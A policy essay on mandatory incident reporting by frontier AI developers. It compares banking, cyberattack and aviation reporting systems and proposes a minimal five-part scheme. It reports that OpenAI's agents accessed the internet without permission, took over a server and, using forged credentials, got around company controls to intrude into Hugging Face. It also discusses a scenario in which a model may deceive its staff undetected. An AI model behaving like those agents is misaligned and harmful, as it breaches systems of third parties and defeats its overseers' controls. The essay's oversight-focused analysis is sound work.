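Incident reports work best when small failures come before large ones. This happened at OpenAI, where agents reached the internet without permission in May and took over a server in June, before the July intrusion. That intrusion may in turn have given defenders outside OpenAI some notice of deliberate attacks, because OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to copy the way its agents worked together.

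But a lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a company that ran 1,000 tests would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

of seeing even one intrusion. It could truthfully report a clean record 24 times out of 25, then put the model to work on millions of tasks. The real risk varied a great deal between tests (four of the six runs involved the same victim), so a company whose tests happened to avoid the dangerous setup would have learned even less.

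A new model can also fail in ways that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. It published this on July 20, the same day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. A report on such failures can reach an agency before the public gets a model, but only after the model has failed at least once.

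For some dangers, waiting for a first failure is unacceptable. A model that can hack will usually be involved in smaller intrusions before it causes a disaster, but a model that can help design a pathogen may be misused without any such warning, because the person using it can do the remaining work in a private laboratory. The developer might see only a few odd conversations in its logs, or nothing at all if the person is running a stolen or open-weight copy, so the first clear incident could be an outbreak. A biodefense agency therefore needs to know what the model can do before anyone has misused it, and an incident report cannot provide that.

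## Whether agencies can use and protect what they receive

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that an intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion almost three weeks earlier. A spokesperson for the office, which receives the reports, told Mission Local (2026) that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But the law can easily be read to require a report in this case, since the agents used forged credentials to get around OpenAI's controls. If the office keeps to its narrow reading, companies will learn not to report such events.

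How well a reporting law works depends on both the companies that write reports and the people who receive them. Officials have to judge what a report means, get it to somebody who can act, and keep it from anyone who would misuse it. Banks and pilots have reported to American authorities for decades, and a law on cyberattacks will soon require many more companies to report. All three systems have lessons for AI, although none was designed for a group as small as a dozen developers.

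### Bank reports and "crying wolf"

Banks must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Criminals respond by splitting their deposits into smaller sums, much as a developer might keep a training run just below a compute threshold. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file suspicious activity reports, and regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague.

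*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how reports can overwhelm a reporting system. In its model, a bank pays to check a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. Authorities fine the bank if it fails to report a transaction that they later prove was laundering, but not if it reports an innocent customer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one transaction in 20 is laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The chance that a suspicious-looking transaction is laundering is

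(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%,

and for a clean-looking one it is about 0.58%. The bank will report even the clean-looking transaction if the fine it expects for silence exceeds the cost of reporting:

*β* × *I* × *F* > *c*

Here *β* is the 0.58%, *I* is the chance that the authorities investigate an unreported transaction, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of filing. If *I* is 10% and a report costs $100, any fine above about $172,000 makes the bank report everything. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering then falls back to 5%, the authorities' estimate before they received any reports. Very small fines also fail, because if each check costs $10, a fine below about $5,300 makes it cheaper for the bank not to check.

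Surprisingly, the model implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more serious. Officials investigate serious crimes more often, so banks already take a greater risk by not reporting them. If *I* doubles to 20%, the upper limit drops to $86,000, and a $100,000 fine that used to produce selective reporting now leads to excessive reporting. Takáts also suggested a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole, and a fine-free period for banks that report well.

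His evidence came from the United States, where fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after September 2001. Evidence from Italy points the other way. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

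In the United States, banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, along with 21.5 million currency transaction reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Sources told BuzzFeed News that most suspicious activity reports are never read. The evidence on currency transaction reports is firmer. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023 using FinCEN's portal. The $10,000 threshold for filing these reports dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have removed at least 90% of them in every year since 2014.

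A report that nobody has opened can still become useful when a name in it comes up later. In 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in 2025, the primary subject already appeared in such reports, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with one. The reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect, which is also why law enforcement agencies resist cuts to reporting. When GAO asked them about doubling the reporting thresholds, which would have reduced suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, they worried about losing intelligence.

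A security agency would want first warnings from AI companies, which are the rarer kind of help. A dozen developers reporting quarterly would send 48 reports a year, few enough for the agency to read them all. The reports would have little value if nobody read them on arrival, because 48 reports don't make a database in which investigators can look up a suspect.

The incentives also differ, since a bank reports on its customers and a developer reports on itself. In Takáts's terms, *c* is tiny for a bank, but for a developer it includes the chance that officials restrict its main product. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a company that expected a report to cost it more than that would save money by not filing, even if it was certain to be caught and fined, though damage to its reputation might change the calculation. Lower fines are therefore probably the wrong lesson to take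 from banking, because the greater danger is that developers won't report. Unnecessary material is more likely to build up within each report, because once a report is due, adding another cautious paragraph takes almost no effort.

The teams that review banks' suspicious activity reports are worth copying for frontier AI. The IRS leads or takes part in these teams in 94 federal court districts, where they meet regularly to pick out the reports that need action and assign each lead to an agency. One such team would be enough for frontier AI, and it should also tell companies which reports were useful. FinCEN has struggled to do that because it gets too little feedback from law enforcement, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

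### Cyberattack reports and the fight over definitions

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report a serious cyberattack to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them. It sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report.

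Much of the delay comes from disagreement over who has to report and what counts as an incident. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarizes objections that the proposed definition would bring CISA too many reports of minor incidents, overlap with other rules and collect sensitive information from victims. CISA held another round of public meetings in 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies could not check this as of early October because the final text was not public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

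The cost estimates for the proposed rule are useful because they include the government's side. Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* gives CISA's figures: 316,244 organizations covered, 210,525 reports, $1.4 billion in costs for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. SecurityWeek adds that the total covers 11 years. Per report, industry would spend

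$1.4 billion / 210,525 ≈ $6,650,

and the government about $5,700. Receiving a report would cost nearly as much as sending one, a cost that the argument over the burden on AI companies usually leaves out.

Congress might be able to settle definitions for AI much faster, because officials could go through 20 sample incidents with a dozen developers in a day, while CIRCIA's wording has to work for hundreds of thousands of organizations that CISA will never meet. But AI developers have no shared vocabulary as well established as the one in cybersecurity. CISA's new reporting form, published in November, uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of what intruders do, in its questions about attacks. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is a start toward a similar vocabulary for AI.

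Under CIRCIA, CISA also collects reports from victims, who usually know what happened to them but not what caused it. CISA would therefore be the obvious agency to match a victim's report with a developer's, which nobody did in time in the case of Hugging Face and OpenAI.

### Aviation's neutral recipient

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's.

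The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details, then issue alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The program receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but because they are voluntary, they cannot show how common a hazard is.

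Two parts of this design work poorly for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but everyone in the industry would have recognized OpenAI in an account of agents breaking into Hugging Face, even with its name removed. Pilots also mainly fear punishment, which the FAA can promise to waive. A developer may be more afraid of protective action, such as an order to take a model offline, and officials can't promise to leave a dangerous model running in exchange for an honest report.

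Individual employees resemble pilots more closely than companies do. An engineer who disabled a monitor by mistake, and noticed before anything happened, might report it to a neutral body that kept names from both the employer and the regulator. There are too few developers for the body to hide which company was involved, but the engineer could be any one of thousands of employees.

A neutral body would need technical staff and secure buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving federally funded research centers a role in assessing how the government tests frontier models. These centers, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by the nonprofit MITRE, work under government contracts and don't depend on developers' money. The same qualities would suit them to receiving reports, although the proposal doesn't cover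 that. MITRE already holds safety data from competing airlines in a separate program with the FAA.

### Who would read the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services, best known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, has at least one AI specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study. But even staff who understand the reports would have limited options for acting on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not provide for an emergency response, and argues that a federal law should give experts the authority to plan for a catastrophe and act.

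CAISI has more relevant expertise because it tests models. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 to set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That was a small sum even then, and CAISI now has testing agreements with five companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyzes a proposal by OpenAI under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. She points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's ability to keep up. The 30 days of early access under the current voluntary program are likewise of little use if the testers are busy.

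The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, within the part of the agency that works with private companies on cybersecurity. The center has the classified knowledge that CAISI lacks, but the NSA keeps its staff numbers and budget secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it could handle more reports. CISA has had trouble filling posts. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was about to hire for them while finishing the CIRCIA rule.

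How many people would it take? Suppose a dozen developers each send ten reports a year, counting routine ones and incidents, and a specialist spends three days on each. With 220 working days a year, that takes

(120 × 3) / 220 ≈ 1.6 people.

If a quarter of the reports need a follow-up of 30 person-days, that work would take about four more people. Keeping one qualified person on duty around the clock takes about five more, since a week has 168 hours and one employee covers perhaps 35 of them. The total is about 11 people, who would cost $3.3 million a year at $300,000 each, including overhead. For comparison, FinCEN's budget request for 2027 includes a $25 million increase.

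These figures are guesses, but they suggest that most staff time would go into follow-up and readiness rather than reading reports, and that money would not be the main problem. As with inspectors, the hard part would be finding and keeping a few people who understand frontier models and can get security clearances.

Agencies also need practice in handling reports. Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's national security advisers, with regular drills. A drill would show whether a report that arrived outside working hours reached someone who could act on it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident reports (which to handle first) among the choices California still has to make.

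### Passing a report on

Reports often go to agencies that can't use them. A developer might tell CAISI that its model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but the people who need to know work in biodefense. Khan thinks the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not exist in usable form, and that this problem "may well dwarf" the difficulty of gathering the information. She may be right, since collecting 120 documents is easy compared with setting up those arrangements.

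SB 53 allows California officials to send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Johnson noted that even the copies for lawmakers may be redacted. Other systems set different limits on sharing.

| Reports | Who else may see them | Limit on use against whoever reported |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' suspicious activity reports | 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search them | The bank's customers cannot sue it for filing |
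| Cyberattack reports under CIRCIA | Relevant federal agencies | Agencies generally may not regulate a company using information they got only from its report |
| Pilots' reports to NASA | The FAA, after NASA removes names | No use in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes |
| AI surveys under the Defense Production Act (2024 plan) | No publication, unless secrecy would harm the national defense | None on acting on the answers |
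| AI incident reports under SB 53 | State lawmakers, the governor, state agencies, the federal government | No general limit |

More readers make a leak more likely. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an investigation based on a huge trove of leaked suspicious activity reports. The risk depends less on how many people may ask to see a report than on how many copies exist. If each agency's system has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year (an invented figure), and four agencies each hold a copy, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

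1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%.

One well-guarded store that the other agencies can consult would keep the risk near 2%. But a single breach could expose every company at once, and foreign intelligence services would have more reason to attempt one. The best arrangement is probably a shared store of short reports that omit the most dangerous details. Officials who need to know exactly how a company protects its model weights could read those details on the company's premises.

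Secrecy laws protect companies' reports against disclosure by officials more than against theft. Under the Defense Production Act, an official who willfully discloses confidential submissions can go to prison for up to a year. Exemptions from public-records laws keep rivals and journalists from getting the reports by request. CISA already offers similar protection for cyber information that companies submit voluntarily. But some of these protections can lapse. In November, business groups were asking Congress to renew the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law for another 10 years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

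### What officials may do with it

Keeping a report secret does not stop the government from using it against the company. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the OpenAI intrusion. If OpenAI had filed an incident report, SB 53 would have given the company no general protection against his use of the report.

CIRCIA offers a compromise that could work for AI. It bars agencies from regulating a company on the basis of information obtained solely from its report, and it bars the report itself from use in court. Investigators can still use the same facts if they find them another way. A similar rule for AI would need an exception for urgent danger, so that officials could restrict a model without waiting for a second source. Developers would still fear that exception, but any system that let the government act on warnings would raise the same fear. The law could at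 least require officials to choose the mildest measure that would deal with the danger and to explain their choice to the company in writing.

Complete immunity would be worse, because a developer could report a dangerous capability, release the model, and later argue that the government had known about it. BuzzFeed News found a similar problem in banking, where banks could report a suspicious transaction, process it anyway and keep the profit, with almost no fear of prosecution. A reporting law should state that receiving a report does not mean approving what it describes.

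Favoritism is harder to prevent because it leaves less evidence. The government buys AI from the same companies that would report to it. A procurement official who knew that one bidder's next model had failed its safety tests could quietly favor a competitor or tell the competitor what to improve. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so advance knowledge of a serious incident would also be worth money to an investor. Officials who read the reports should not buy AI for the government or own shares in the companies, and the reporting system should record who opens each report. If the government wants test results for a purchase, it can openly ask every bidder for them.

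### Secrecy and accountability

Secrecy protects companies, but it can also hide officials' failure to act on a warning. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the classified standard for covered models, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that the research centers assess the standard while cleared officials keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but the centers already have secure facilities and staff.

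Outsiders often learn how well a secret system works only by accident. Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the American anti-money-laundering system "expansive, expensive" and important, but find public and academic debate about it extremely limited. The public learned a good deal about how banks and officials used suspicious activity reports when the reports were leaked, but the leak also exposed confidential information that banks had provided in good faith.

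GAO's audit of cash reports is a better model. GAO could calculate its 5.4% figure because FinCEN's portal records which reports agencies open, and auditors had a legal right to those records. The audit showed that most of the reports went unused without publishing anyone's bank details. An auditor with the right clearances could do the same for AI reports, checking how long each one went unread, who read it, whether it reached the right agency and what happened next.

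Public statistics on AI reporting would be less revealing than those on banking. FinCEN can publish totals from about 335,000 businesses without identifying any of them. If six developers file reports and the government announces that it issued one security order, journalists will soon work out which company received it. The government could publish annual totals that combine milder responses, such as questions and tests, and release details of severe ones only after a delay, while giving congressional committees the full record immediately.

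Some decisions need no secrecy. California's officials had to explain their reading of SB 53 at the August hearing because the intrusion was already public. If OpenAI had told only the state, they could have decided that no report was due without any lawmaker knowing to ask. The office could publish its interpretation of the law, with invented examples of what does and does not qualify, without revealing anything about a real company. Companies would then know what to report, and lawmakers could see whether the law covered the events they meant it to cover.

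## The smallest report that would still change decisions

The value of a report depends on how often a model needs officials' attention, how much harm officials can prevent, and how often the report misleads them. Nobody knows these quantities for frontier AI, but a calculation with made-up values shows which errors a government can tolerate.

### What a report is worth

Suppose 2% of new frontier models need an intervention, such as an order restricting access. If officials miss one, the loss is $1 billion, which is also the property damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. An intervention costs $50 million per model, mainly in lost sales, and prevents the whole loss.

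Without reports, officials have to treat every model alike. Intervening each time would cost 50 per model, while doing nothing has an expected cost of

0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

Doing nothing is therefore the better choice, even though one model in 50 leads to a disaster.

Now suppose developers' reports raise an alarm for 80% of the models that need intervention and for 10% of those that don't. Real alarms then occur for 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 of all models, and false alarms for 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. If officials intervene after every alarm, the expected cost is

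(0.016 + 0.098) × 50 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 5.7 + 4 = 9.7.

That is less than half the cost of having no report, although only 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14% of the alarms are real. Because the loss is 20 times the cost of intervening, acting on an alarm lowers the expected cost whenever more than 5% of alarms are real.

Too many false alarms still ruin the report. If half of the harmless models set one off, acting on every alarm costs

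(0.016 + 0.49) × 50 + 4 = 29.3,

which is worse than doing nothing. Only about 3% of the alarms are now real, so officials should ignore them all, and the report is worthless. With these numbers, that happens once the false-alarm rate passes about 31%.

But officials can ask questions before deciding whether to ignore an alarm or restrict a model. Suppose an inquiry costs 1, including the company's time, and confirms 95% of real cases but also wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

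| Source of cost | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries after alarms | 0.114 × 1 | 0.11 |
| Interventions after confirmed alarms | (0.016 × 0.95 + 0.098 × 0.05) × 50 | 1.01 |
| Real cases without an alarm | 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 | 4.00 |
| Real cases that the inquiry dismisses | 0.016 × 0.05 × 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 5.92 |

The inquiry also helps when the first report is crude. Even if half of the harmless models set off an alarm, the total with an inquiry is only about 7.3, which is lower than for a fairly good report without one. A longer form could bring the total down to about 5.4 without an inquiry, but only by halving both kinds of error, so that it caught 90% of real cases with 5% false alarms. Adding questions to a form is unlikely to achieve that, particularly if lawyers answer them. A short first report plus a right to ask questions can therefore work better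 than a long form.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so an inquiry is equally reliable whatever caused the alarm. If officials only reread the test results that misled the developer, they will confirm every false alarm, and the cost will go back up to about 9.8. They should look at other evidence, such as the raw data, or run their own test.

People who favor government inspection could object that officials might skip the report and make the same inquiry about every model. With these numbers they would be right by a small margin, since that costs

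1 + (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) × 50 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5.4.

It would also take about nine times as many inquiries, and the government already struggles to find people who can make them. The advantage disappears once an inquiry costs more than about 1.6. So the choice between reports and inspection depends partly on how scarce good inspectors are.

The 2% figure may be much too high. Even then, the report with follow-up is worth reading as long as more than about one model in 2,000 needs intervention. That threshold rises to about one in 700 if the tenfold paperwork estimate of $667,000 is charged to a single model. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are very unlikely could reasonably believe the true rate is below both thresholds, in which case the report would not be worth reading.

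### Which questions to ask

A question belongs in a short report if the company already has the answer and that answer could change what officials do soon. The table ranks seven candidate questions by these two criteria. The ranking is a judgment, and an agency with a different job might change it. A biodefense office, for instance, would put capability jumps first.

| Rank | Item | Decision it could change | Does the company have the answer? |
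|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incidents | Whether to warn defenders or other developers today | Yes, once staff notice the event |
| 2 | Strongest model in internal use | Whether to test a model that may never go on sale | Yes, though its permissions may be scattered across teams |
| 3 | Capability jumps | Which model to test first, and which defenders to prepare | Mostly, from its own tests |
| 4 | Planned training runs | When to have testers ready | Yes, in its budget |
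| 5 | Protection of weights | Whether to offer help or order better security | Yes, but the details are dangerous to write down |
| 6 | Safeguards | Whether a dangerous ability needs a restriction | Partly; a useful answer is long |
| 7 | AI's share of research work | How quickly other preparations must move | Partly; companies have no agreed way to measure it |

Incidents come first because something has already gone wrong. Unreleased internal models come next because officials can learn about them only through the report, whereas they can eventually test released models without the company's help.

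The useful facts about the internal model are its name, the date the company began using it, and what it may do without a person's approval. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call the last of these an "AI permission list" in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. It is one of their 14 proposed measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, and they count it among the most feasible starting points for a company that wants to know how automation affects oversight. Someone would still have to define the actions of interest, collect the permissions from every team and update the list regularly.

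Reports on capability jumps could also build on companies' existing work. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), frontier companies' safety policies include thresholds for a model's ability to automate AI research. A developer could report in one sentence whether it has reached one of them. It should also give its best estimate and a range, because a bare "not yet," like the one in Anthropic's public August report, doesn't show how close the company is to the threshold.

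For planned training runs, officials need to know only how large each run will be and in which months it will happen. Kolt and colleagues wanted details of data and training methods, but officials probably wouldn't reschedule a test because of how a company filters its data.

Safeguards rank low because they hardly matter unless a model has a dangerous ability. If every developer had to describe them in detail, most of the descriptions would go unread. Officials can ask for a description after a developer reports a new ability. Weight protection also works better as a brief entry, such as the date and result of the last outside test, with the details kept on the company's premises.

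### Reporting on AI that builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, would move the last item in the table much higher. In October 2026 it proposed that AI companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), the group's August plan for federal law, had already described such filings, and it also includes binding safety standards and government examinations.

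The August plan models its schedule on that of American public companies, which file a regular report every quarter and a separate notice soon after certain important events. ARI would require frontier developers to file a confidential report on AI research each quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of the research AI does. The plan covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

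In each quarterly filing, developers would report how much of their computing power goes to autonomous AI work in each of four broad categories. They would also describe how people review that work, including the share of AI outputs that a person examines. ARI wants these figures to be auditable. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did, but only as a supplement.

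A review rate can look better than it is. Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 pieces of research work a week and the company reviews 20% of them. If five people do all the reviewing in 40-hour weeks, they have

(5 × 40 × 60) / 2,000 = 6 minutes

for each one, which is too short to check an experiment. ARI seems to have anticipated this. Its test of meaningful oversight asks whether the volume and speed of AI outputs still allow people to assess each action properly, as well as whether they can step in before anyone uses the output.

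ARI gives three reasons for singling out this subject. Automated research could speed up every other danger, including hacking and weapons development. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so a reporting system becomes harder to set up just as governments need it more. And nobody can settle the argument over self-improving AI while companies hold most of the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes how some observers see the start of a loop in which AI keeps improving AI, while others look at the same tools and see something much more mundane.

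The weak point is the definition of self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the term covers using a coding agent to improve training software, or having the agent run experiments and pick the best results. He was objecting to proposals to ban or pause self-improvement, and he says he is cautious about new regulation and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. His questions apply less to a reporting requirement, because a company can describe what its agents do without deciding whether to call it self-improvement.

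ARI's numbers still depend on measurement rules, which ARI leaves to the regulator. If a company's AI agents use 5% of its research computing themselves, and the experiments they choose and launch use another 60%, the share that goes to autonomous work is either 5% or 65%, depending on whether the experiments count. Chan and colleagues suggest the distribution of computing power as a promising subject for confidential reports to governments, but they note that somebody still has to develop systems for classifying it.

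Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring the "capital share," the percentage of AI research spending that goes to computing. A finance department could work it out fairly easily. If a company spends $9 billion on research computing and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 90%. A rise to 95% might mean that AI is replacing researchers, that chips have become more expensive, or that the company has planned an unusually large run. Chan and colleagues warn that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and recommend using several.

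A reasonable compromise would be to let each developer choose a definition for its share of autonomous work, write it down, and keep it for at least two years. The figures would not be comparable between companies, but an agency mainly needs to know whether the share at one company has jumped, which a consistent series would show. Waiting for a perfect definition would lose the early figures, which nobody could reliably reconstruct later.

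ARI's legal protections would suit any reporting requirement. They would protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith, and nobody would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. ARI would penalize knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records. A truthful filing could still lead to a halt in a company's work, because ARI would also let senior officials stop a dangerous activity immediately, for 72 hours before they had to go to court. Such an order would not count as a penalty for disclosure, but the company might see it as one.

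### A scheme in five parts

Parts of these proposals and laws can form a much smaller scheme, in which a developer files one page and then reports only what changes. Ideas marked "Inferred" in the table follow from the evidence on incidents, costs and agencies, but no published proposal or law contains them in that form.

| Part | What the developer does | Taken from published proposals or laws | Inferred |
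|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | Files one page and keeps it accurate | Six months' notice of training runs (2024 rule); figures on AI's research work (ARI) | The choice of items and the one-page limit |
| Update on change | Reports a new strongest model, a large jump, a new permission or a new planned run within four business days | The four-day deadline (ARI) | Applying it to anything besides research automation |
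| Urgent alert | Within 72 hours, reports stolen weights, or an agent that got past its limits | The 72 hours (New York and Illinois); the event involving agents (OpenAI's internal rules) | Requiring an alert even if nobody is hurt |
| Follow-up questions | Answers within seven days if it has the facts, and 30 if it has to do new work | The 30 days (2024 rule); the power to examine a company after a filing (ARI) | The seven-day deadline, and one round of questions a year without any alarm |
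| Statement of no change | Each quarter, confirms that the notice is still accurate | The statement itself (2024 rule) | An executive's signature |

A standing notice from an invented developer might contain the following:

- **Contact:** a duty officer who can answer at any hour.
- **Planned runs:** one, of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, from March to June.
- **Strongest model in internal use:** in use since November 9; six points above the last reported model on an agreed test.
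- **What it may do without approval:** change experimental code, but not launch training runs or alter monitoring.
- **The company's own danger thresholds:** reached for hacking; not ruled out for biology; not reached for AI research.
- **AI's research work:** directs 25% of research computing, by the company's stated definition; people review 8% of its output.
- **Protection of weights:** last outside test in August; two serious findings, both fixed.

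A company's staff could probably fill in everything in the notice except the share of research computing within a few days. The notice contains no source code, training methods or security plans, so a leak would embarrass the company and help its rivals a little but would not help anyone steal the model.

The idea of reporting only changes also comes from the 2024 rule. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register that companies that had fully answered its earlier survey would have had to report only additions, updates and changes. The least familiar part is the annual round of unprompted questions, which is included because the largest loss in the calculation, 4 out of 5.9, comes from dangerous models that never set off an alarm. With a dozen developers, it would mean one extra inquiry a month.

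Most of the work would be answering questions, as it should be. A developer might spend 40 hours a year on the notice, 20 on the four statements, 60 on six updates and 150 on three rounds of questions. The total is 270 hours, compared with at least 333 under the official estimate for the 2024 rule. The hours for each task are guesses, and a year with a serious incident would take many more.

The alert would be the least new part legally, since California, New York and Illinois have all enacted incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers companies a single format for the internal-use reports that California, New York and the EU code call for. If a federal agency wanted more detail about internal use than the one page gives, it could often accept a report in that format, so the company wouldn't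 have to write another.

A scheme this modest would also have a better chance of passing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which looked at state bills through June 2026, found that the most pro-regulatory bills had failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. But a law that passes easily isn't necessarily useful, and SB 53's narrow list of incidents may be a result of that modesty.

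Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* sets criteria for policies worth adopting while the risks are still uncertain. Two of them are useful for judging the scheme. A policy should not systematically put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and it should not create an apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. The scheme does fairly well on misuse, because it gives officials no new power to stop a release. It does less well on treating cautious companies fairly, because companies that test more will still send more updates and face more questions. The annual round of questions reduces this disadvantage only if officials use it to ask careless companies what they tested.

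### A routine release

Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of a model that officials already know about. The new version scores two points higher on the agreed test, but it has no new permissions inside the company and reaches no new danger threshold. The developer does not have to send an update. At the end of the quarter, an executive signs the statement of no change, and officials take no action.

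In the numerical example, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that a model needs intervention from 2% to

0.004 / 0.886 ≈ 0.45%.

When the scheme clears a developer, officials have a good reason to spend their time elsewhere, but they haven't certified anything. A version that had become much better at one dangerous task, but no better on the general test, could still get through if the company had not tested for that task. The agency should therefore avoid telling companies that they have "passed," because customers and courts might take the word literally.

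### A powerful model kept inside the company

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a new model speeds up its developer's research tenfold. In the scenario, evaluations also show that the model can find serious new flaws in the software that contains it. This is a hard test because the danger comes from internal use.

Under the scheme, officials would have known about the training run for months. When the company began using the model for research, it would have had four business days to send an update. If it began on Tuesday, January 5, 2027, the update would be due on Monday, January 11. A quarterly summary like California's would not be due until March 31 at the earliest, 85 days after the research use began. If research really ran at ten times its old speed, the company would make more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace in those 85 days, compared with about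 two months' worth by January 11.

The update should prompt officials to ask who can stop the model, which of its actions nobody reviews, and what the company would do if it found that the model had deceived its staff. They might also ask to test the model. The company could refuse, since this scheme would require it to answer questions but not to allow tests, though officials would learn something from a refusal.

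The deeper problem in the scenario is that the evaluators do not believe they could tell if the model was lying or planning a later deception. No questionnaire would solve this, because the company can truthfully report that it doesn't know. A government would then need its own testers and some authority to act on uncertain evidence, and a reporting law provides neither. The report would at least let officials start discussing what to do with the company's staff in January. Without it, they might hear about the model from a frightened employee.

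### A small firm with a cheap, strong model

The scheme would miss a start-up that spends $5 million to distill a leading model into a smaller one that is nearly as good at hacking. The start-up has no large training run, so neither ARI's two thresholds nor a trigger based on research spending would cover it. It would not have to send a notice or an alert, and officials would first learn about the model when it appeared online.

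The damage depends on how the firm releases the model. If it sells access, officials can test the model within days and, if the law lets them designate a developer, ask for a standing notice. The firm could still withdraw or fix the model. If it publishes the weights, a notice the next day comes too late to change any decision.

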